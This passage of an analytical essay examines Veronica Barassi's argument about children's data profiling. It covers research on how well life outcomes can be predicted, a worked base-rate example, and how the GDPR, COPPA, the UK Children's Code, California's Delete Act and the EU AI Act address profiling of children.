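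The contest covered only six outcomes. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds...*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) used the same study to predict 484 outcomes, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03. For 31% of the outcomes, the chosen model was no better than guessing the average. Some outcomes, such as a teenager's height or the household's income, were much easier to predict. The median R² was 0.11 for outcomes that concerned only a parent and 0.02 for those that concerned only the child. A childhood profile may therefore predict the family's circumstances better than the child's future.

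These researchers used surveys of a few thousand families, while a large company may have data traces from millions of people. More people would not necessarily solve the problem. In *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data*, Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026) asked 147 researchers to predict which adults in the Netherlands would have a child within three years. One version of the task used official records covering about six million people. The best model found 64% of those who had a child, but only 55% of the people it picked had one. Adding data beyond about 100,000 people made little difference, and a large language model did no better than older methods. Even a perfect model would have made mistakes, because conception and pregnancy depend partly on chance.

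The other version used a survey of only 1,382 people. Of those its best model predicted would have a child, about 91% did, but the model missed a third of the births. The survey had asked people whether they intended to have a child, and a simple model using only that answer matched or beat 62% of the entries. These results support Barassi's conclusion that lives are hard to predict, but they weaken one of her reasons, since what people said about themselves was the most useful information available.

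Prediction methods may improve. In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on life histories written as sequences of events. They argue that older methods lose information by ignoring the order of events. Short-term predictions are probably easier, because less can happen in a few weeks than in six years. A company might predict a parent's next purchase quite well but have little idea what her baby will be like at 20.

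### Using a prediction to make a decision

A test that is usually right can still be wrong about most of the people it flags. In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 children will later commit a serious crime, and a test is right about 90% of those 50 and 90% of the other 950. It would correctly flag 45 children and wrongly flag 95, so about two-thirds of the flagged children would never commit a serious crime.

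| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will commit a serious crime | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Will not | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

The test flags 140 children and is wrong about 95 of them, or 68%. The wrong flags outnumber the correct ones because far more children will never commit a serious crime than will commit one. Assuming that no child will commit one would be right 95% of the time, compared with 90% for the test, but it would help nobody. The life-outcome studies suggest that 90% is very generous for a prediction made years ahead.

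Whether such a test is acceptable depends on what happens to the 140 children. If they get extra tutoring, the 95 mistakes waste some money and perhaps embarrass some children. If deputies start visiting their homes, 95 families suffer for something their child was never going to do. A decision also needs a reason beyond the prediction, since even a correct forecast that a boy will steal a car in five years would not justify punishing his family now.

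The same distinction helps explain how profiles can be both intimate and inaccurate, as Barassi calls them in the talk. A company may know that a woman is pregnant because she told an app, as Flo's users did, and still guess wrongly about her child. Exposing this private fact can harm her, and acting on the wrong guess can harm the child. More data might improve the guess, but it would also expose more of the family's life, so Barassi cannot be asking only for more accurate profiles.

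### The Human Error Project

Barassi took the argument further with the Human Error Project, which she launched at the University of St. Gallen in September 2020. In *The Human Error Project*, a post about its origins, she writes that parents in her earlier research had told her how algorithms "falsely" read them, and that she realised the same could happen to anyone. The project covered adults as well as children.

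The Human Error Project's *Aim, Questions and Visions* adds a third problem to bias and inaccuracy: people often cannot explain an AI system's prediction or hold anyone responsible for it. This problem applies even when a prediction is right. The team's wording is also slightly more cautious than the talk's. It calls such systems "often (if not always) somehow fallacious in reading humans", while Barassi said in the talk that AI can't profile humans.

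In *Artificial Intelligence, Data Privacy and the Datafied Citizen* (2021), Barassi repeated the talk's list of uses and added school admissions. She also mentioned a Hong Kong school that used software to identify pupils' emotions from their faces and to predict their grades. This example is closer to the technology she warned about than the Pasco case is, but she gave no evidence of how accurate the software was or what the school did with the predictions.

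Barassi's *AI Errors?* describes the project's first report, published in December 2022, which examined 520 articles from 15 newspapers in Germany, France and the UK. The team also planned 100 interviews with people in the media, civil society and technology. This research can show how Europeans argue about AI errors but not how often AI makes them, because newspapers have little reason to report correct profiles.

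In a London School of Economics blog post about the report, Barassi put more weight on the categories that engineers give machines. She argued that these are mostly Western and that even the idea of a person differs between cultures. By this reasoning, a profile could match its own categories perfectly and still misdescribe someone. That makes her position harder to refute or support with accuracy tests.

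In the University of St. Gallen's podcast *Machines That Fail Us #1* (March 2024), Barassi and her team still held that AI errors were "more profound and systemic" than technical glitches. At a conference that June, covered in the university's *When Machines Fail Us* (2024), she said of these technologies, "We cannot rely on them." She also asked how using AI affects people's own judgement, a question she had not raised in her Denver talk.

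## Why Barassi wants a political solution, and what governments have done

Barassi ends her talk by asking for government action, rather than advising parents to delete an app or post fewer photographs, because she says the problem is "about systems, not individuals". She spends only a few seconds of the talk on this point and gives most of her reasons in her writing.

One is that nobody can read the terms. On an evening in September 2018, she clicked on a link to an article in an Italian magazine. To comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, the site offered to show her which companies would receive her data. In the article from her book, Barassi says that she counted 439 privacy policies. Two privacy researchers, Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor, had estimated in 2008 that an average policy takes eight to ten minutes to read. At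 that speed, Barassi would have needed between 58 and 73 hours to find out what happened to one click. The same researchers put the total for an average American at 201 hours a year. (Barassi says this assumes visits to 119 websites a year, but the sum only works if it is 119 a month.)

Knowing more does not seem to help much either. Alicia, a mother in Los Angeles who appears in Barassi's 2018 chapter, had worked in advertising and knew how companies profile customers. She still posted her children's photographs on Facebook and had an app-operated surveillance system in their bedroom. Barassi had studied privacy policies for her research, yet she gave the indoor play area her daughters' details without reading the terms, because otherwise she would have had to tell a four-year-old she could not join her friends. These are only anecdotes, but they suggest that ignorance is not the main problem.

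A family that refuses may also gain less than it hopes. Child Data Citizen's *Coerced Digital Participation* points out that companies often sort people by group, such as ethnicity or class, so they can guess things about a child from what they know of similar families. One refusal also gives a company little reason to change, since it loses one household out of millions. Caution still has some value, because a mother who never installs a feeding app leaves no record in it. But she will have more trouble avoiding the school's homework platform.

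In her 2021 article for the University of St. Gallen, Barassi writes that individual consent "becomes meaningless" when people cannot opt out, and that the GDPR falls short partly for this reason. She calls for a "collective demand" to protect freedom of expression, self-representation and non-discrimination. She deliberately leaves privacy off that list because she thinks the debate has focused too much on privacy and individual responsibility.

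TED's description of the talk, which appears with the transcript on Amara, gives a different impression. According to the description, Barassi "urges parents to look twice at digital terms and conditions". She gives no such advice in the talk, and her research suggests that it would achieve very little. The description also mentions demanding protections, which is closer to her point, but a parent who read nothing else would probably think that the remedy starts with reading the terms more carefully.

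### Can companies do "whatever they want"?

Under the law in 2019, the talk's opening line about terms and conditions was wrong in Europe and exaggerated in the United States.

The GDPR had applied since May 2018. Consent is one of six legal grounds it allows for using personal data, and a company that relies on consent must get it for a specific purpose and let people withdraw it. Even with consent, the company may collect only the data that purpose requires and must delete the data when it no longer needs it. An online service that relies on consent needs a parent's consent for children below an age that each country sets between 13 and 16. The regulation also restricts fully automated decisions with serious effects, and its preamble says that such decisions should not be made about children.

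Consent that people cannot refuse is usually invalid under the GDPR, so Barassi concedes too much when she writes in 2021 that companies "track us legally" through meaningless consent. Her complaint about enforcement is stronger, because enforcement can be very slow. Britain's data regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), fined TikTok £12.7 million in April 2023, partly for using the data of under-13s without parental consent between 2018 and 2020. A child who joined at ten in 2018 was about 15 when the fine was issued.

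The US Congress passed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) in 1998. According to the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the rule that implements the act, certain websites and apps need verifiable parental consent before they collect personal information from children under 13, and parents can have that information deleted. The version of the rule in force in 2019 also let parents agree to collection without agreeing to disclosure to third parties. Two months before Barassi spoke in Denver, Google agreed to pay $170 million to settle claims that YouTube had broken the rule.

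But COPPA does not cover most of Barassi's examples. It applies to data that companies collect from children, not data about children that they collect from adults, so it does not protect a mother who logs her baby's naps or searches for advice about miscarriage. It protects only children under 13, and most of the students on the brokers' lists were older. The FTC's *Complying with COPPA* explains that the rule covers a general-audience service only if it has "actual knowledge" that it is collecting data from a child under 13, which gives a company a reason not to find out how old its users are. The main federal law on medical privacy applies to doctors and insurers but not to most consumer apps. The main limits on an American company with a baby-tracking app were a general ban on unfair and deceptive practices, some state laws and the company's own promises. Barassi's opening line was therefore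 more accurate for her audience in Denver than for the parents she had interviewed in London.

Penalties have not always changed companies' behaviour. Musical.ly, the app that became TikTok, agreed in February 2019 to pay $5.7 million over alleged COPPA violations. TikTok has since agreed to pay $400 million, one of the largest sums recovered under COPPA, to settle new claims that it illegally collected data from under-13s, according to Law360's *TikTok Inks $400M Deal With DOJ To End Kids' Privacy Suit*.

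### A human right or private property

Barassi wants governments to recognise "that our data rights are our human rights". The EU had already done so in one sense, because its Charter of Fundamental Rights, legally binding since 2009, lists the protection of personal data as a separate right. Barassi still finds European law inadequate, so she must be asking for more than recognition.

The slogan's other requirements would depend on the right in question. A right to privacy limits what a company may collect, while a right against discrimination also applies to data the company obtained openly, as when a university uses race to choose which pupils see its advertisements. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child gives children their own right to privacy and protects them from economic exploitation. McCullagh (2016), who used the convention and the EU charter to evaluate the GDPR, counted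 profiling and advertising without consent as such exploitation. These treaties bind governments, so a child can seldom use one directly against an app maker. A government first has to turn the right into rules for companies, and the United States has never ratified the convention.

A child's own right could also restrict her parents. American law tends to favor the parents instead, which the legal scholar Stacey Steinberg, quoted in Archbold et al. (2021), traces to a strong tradition of parental control. COPPA, for example, leaves the decision to the parent. If the right belongs to the child, it is much less obvious that her mother can give it up by clicking "agree". This would strengthen Barassi's case against relying on parental consent, even from the few parents who read everything they agree to.

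In her October 2019 interview with TEDxMileHigh, Barassi called data "our private property" and, in her next answer, a human right. The two ideas lead to different policies because property can be sold. Ownership would give families a familiar claim against anyone who took their data without asking. That seems to be what Barassi had in mind, since she added that data cannot be "taken from us at will". But if families owned their data, a government might make companies pay for it, and parents could sell their child's records. The money would most tempt poor families, whom she worries about most. If data is instead a human right that can't be given up, nobody can sell it, and a government can ban a harmful use even if parents have agreed to it.

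It is also unclear who would own the data. Barassi spoke of "the data we produce". If producing data makes someone its owner, a mother who types in her baby's feeds owns the baby's record, and a company that works out a profile could claim to own that profile. The talk, given a month later, mentions only human rights, not ownership, and human rights suit her argument better.

### Sharenting, data literacy and age checks

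For Steinberg and other legal scholars, sharenting is a serious problem in itself. A parent who posts about a child's tantrum or illness shows it to people the child knows, and perhaps to strangers who copy any picture. The child cannot object, and the adult who should be protecting her privacy is exposing her. The post can hurt her even if no data broker or algorithm ever uses it, and stricter rules for brokers would not remove it.

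In her nearest thing to a reply, published in Child Data Citizen in March 2019, Barassi argued that the debate should move beyond what parents share and look at where children's social media data goes. This is a good reason to widen the debate, but it does not make the posts harmless. Barassi was also harder on parents in her 2018 chapter, where she called them "co-participants", though often unwilling ones, in coercing their children into digital participation. In her Denver talk, she told them that they were not to blame. A government can deal with both parents' posts and where the data goes. France passed a law in February 2024 that makes protecting a child's image part of a parent's duties and lets a judge stop one parent from posting pictures without the other's agreement.

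Others put more faith in advice and education. UNICEF USA's *How to Protect Your Child's Privacy Online* (2026) gives parents practical tips and warns that a digital record can be impossible to erase. One argument for this approach is that a parent can change an app's settings tonight, whereas the FTC took 12 years to update its 2013 rule. Another is that children will one day have to manage their own data. Gunning's *What does a child's favourite ice cream flavour have to do with...* (2026) describes a proposal by Andrew Manches and colleagues to teach "personal data literacy" from early childhood. A child might record her height on a doorpost, or say that she is "7 out of 10 happy" and discuss whether a number can capture a feeling. Barassi makes a very similar point when she argues that data traces do not mirror people.

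Barassi asked the TEDxMileHigh audience to change their mindset, but she objects to making a child's protection depend on awareness. In Goldsmiths, University of London's *Children 'need protection' from AI home tech*, she complains that "it's left up to parents" despite the GDPR. Amy Shepherd of Open Rights Group, a British campaign group, wants both stronger default privacy settings and teaching that helps under-18s use their rights. This seems sensible, since good defaults protect children whose parents have no time to read privacy tips.

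Laws that protect only children create another problem, because companies must know which users are children. Users may have to prove their age by uploading an identity document or letting software scan their face, and this data is more sensitive than much of the data the law is meant to protect. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, Hancock (2025) argues in *Privacy is For the Children (Too)* that age verification will not keep children safe and restricts both adults and young people. However, the law firm Davis Polk reports that the FTC is encouraging age verification technology while it enforces COPPA.

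Some of Barassi's own proposals have this problem. She has called for companies to delete the data they collect about children through adults' accounts. To do that, a smart speaker's maker would first have to work out which voices belong to children. Rules that protect people of every age would avoid this, and they fit better with the idea of a human right.

### What governments have done since the talk

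The UN's wording came closest to Barassi's. In March 2021 its Committee on the Rights of the Child published General Comment No. 25, which explains how the convention applies online. The committee asks governments to ban the commercial profiling and targeting of children of any age on the basis of their actual or inferred characteristics. The ban would cover wrong guesses about a child as well as true facts. But a general comment is guidance on a treaty, and governments can ignore it without being fined.

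Britain has concentrated on data collection, the first step in Barassi's argument. Its Children's Code, enforceable since 2021, sets 15 standards for digital services that children are likely to use, according to the 5Rights Foundation's *ICO's Children's Code Strategy 2024-25* (2024). Services should collect as little data as they can, start with high privacy settings and leave profiling off unless they have a compelling reason to turn it on. As Barassi wants, the code makes designers responsible for protecting children's privacy, a job that consent forms leave to parents.

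She had sent the ICO evidence in September 2018, while it was preparing the code. In *Home Life Data and Children's Privacy*, which Privacy International's head, Gus Hosein, co-signed, Barassi (2018) argued that smart speakers and security cameras mix children's data with adults' to make "home life data", and that terms written about one person's data do not cover it. Under the finished code, makers of home hubs should plan for users of different ages, but this does not prove that she influenced it, because the ICO heard from many other people and groups. Enforcement began gently, with the ICO warning 11 companies and demanding information from three. In *ICO research illustrates risk to children's data*, the 5Rights Foundation, which campaigns for children's rights online, then urged the ICO to go further.

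In the United States, the FTC published an amended COPPA rule on 22 April 2025 and gave companies a year to comply. They now need separate consent to pass a child's data to third parties, unless the sharing is integral to the service (Nordqvist, 2026, *US children's privacy rule separates ad data sharing from consent to use*). According to Mondaq, a company cannot shut out a family for refusing. This addresses the forced choice that Barassi describes, though only online and for children under 13. Companies must also publish a deletion timetable and cannot keep the data indefinitely. The law firm Venable (2025) suggested that the limits on making money from children's data might have little practical effect. This doubt is reasonable because parents could already refuse disclosure under the old rule. The amended rule still does not cover baby-tracking apps that parents fill in.

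The FTC also dropped its proposals on schools. One would have stopped education companies from using pupils' data commercially, according to Bloomberg Government's *FTC Finalizes Children's Privacy Rule Minimizing Data Collection* (2025). But another would have let school districts consent on parents' behalf. Andrew Liddell, a lawyer whose organisation represents families suing PowerSchool and another education company, told K-12 Dive that there would then have been "no limit" on what a school could authorise.

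California has done the most about the trade in profiles. Since January 2026, its Delete Act of 2023 has let residents send a single deletion request to every registered data broker. The act required brokers to start processing these requests in August 2026 and to check for new ones at least every 45 days. Brokers must also declare whether they collect data about minors or reproductive health. Even the public register is an improvement, since the Fordham researchers needed several years to identify 14 brokers of student data. The system does not cover app makers or search engines that got the data directly from the family. It also still relies on individuals to make the request, though that is far easier than reading 439 policies.

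The EU's AI Act deals mainly with decisions, the third step of the argument. Child Data Citizen's *The Human Error in AI and Children's Rights* (2020) sets out four requests Barassi made while the European Commission was preparing the Act. They are much more precise than anything in the talk.

| Barassi's request in June 2020 | EU law in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Treat all AI that profiles people for decisions as high-risk | Partly met, for uses that the AI Act lists |
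| Tell people about automated decisions and let them appeal to a human | Partly met by the GDPR, for fully automated decisions with serious effects |
| Do not train profiling systems on data gathered before age 18 | No such ban |
| Delete children's data collected through adults' profiles | No automatic deletion, though families can request it |

The act comes quite close to meeting Barassi's first request. A system with a listed use can normally avoid the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk, for example because it does only a narrow procedural task. According to the European Commission's *Article 6*, this exception never applies to a system that profiles people. Barassi was again one of many making such requests. In *Children's rights and AI oversight*, the 5Rights Foundation argued that all AI that affects children should count as high-risk by default. Nothing links the TED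 talk itself to this law or to the others.

The European Commission's *AI Act* lists uses of AI that have been illegal since February 2025, including social scoring, emotion recognition in schools and predicting whether an individual will commit a crime. The ban on emotion recognition would rule out software like the Hong Kong school's. The ban on crime prediction applies only when the prediction rests solely on profiling or personality traits, so police could still make predictions that combined a profile with evidence of an actual offence. A list like Pasco County's could also fall outside the ban if officers compiled it by hand, because the act covers only AI systems.

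The listed high-risk uses include admissions, exam scoring, hiring and credit scoring. The European Commission's *Education and vocational training* says these systems are high-risk because they can determine the course of a person's education and working life, a reason close to Barassi's own. But the rules for them, originally due in August 2026, will now apply from 2 December 2027. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards, the first of which came out only that month. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, complains that the EU has only given itself more time, although her objection is that the act's requirements for companies are too demanding. For now, a university in the EU that uses software to rank applicants has to follow the GDPR but not the new high-risk rules.
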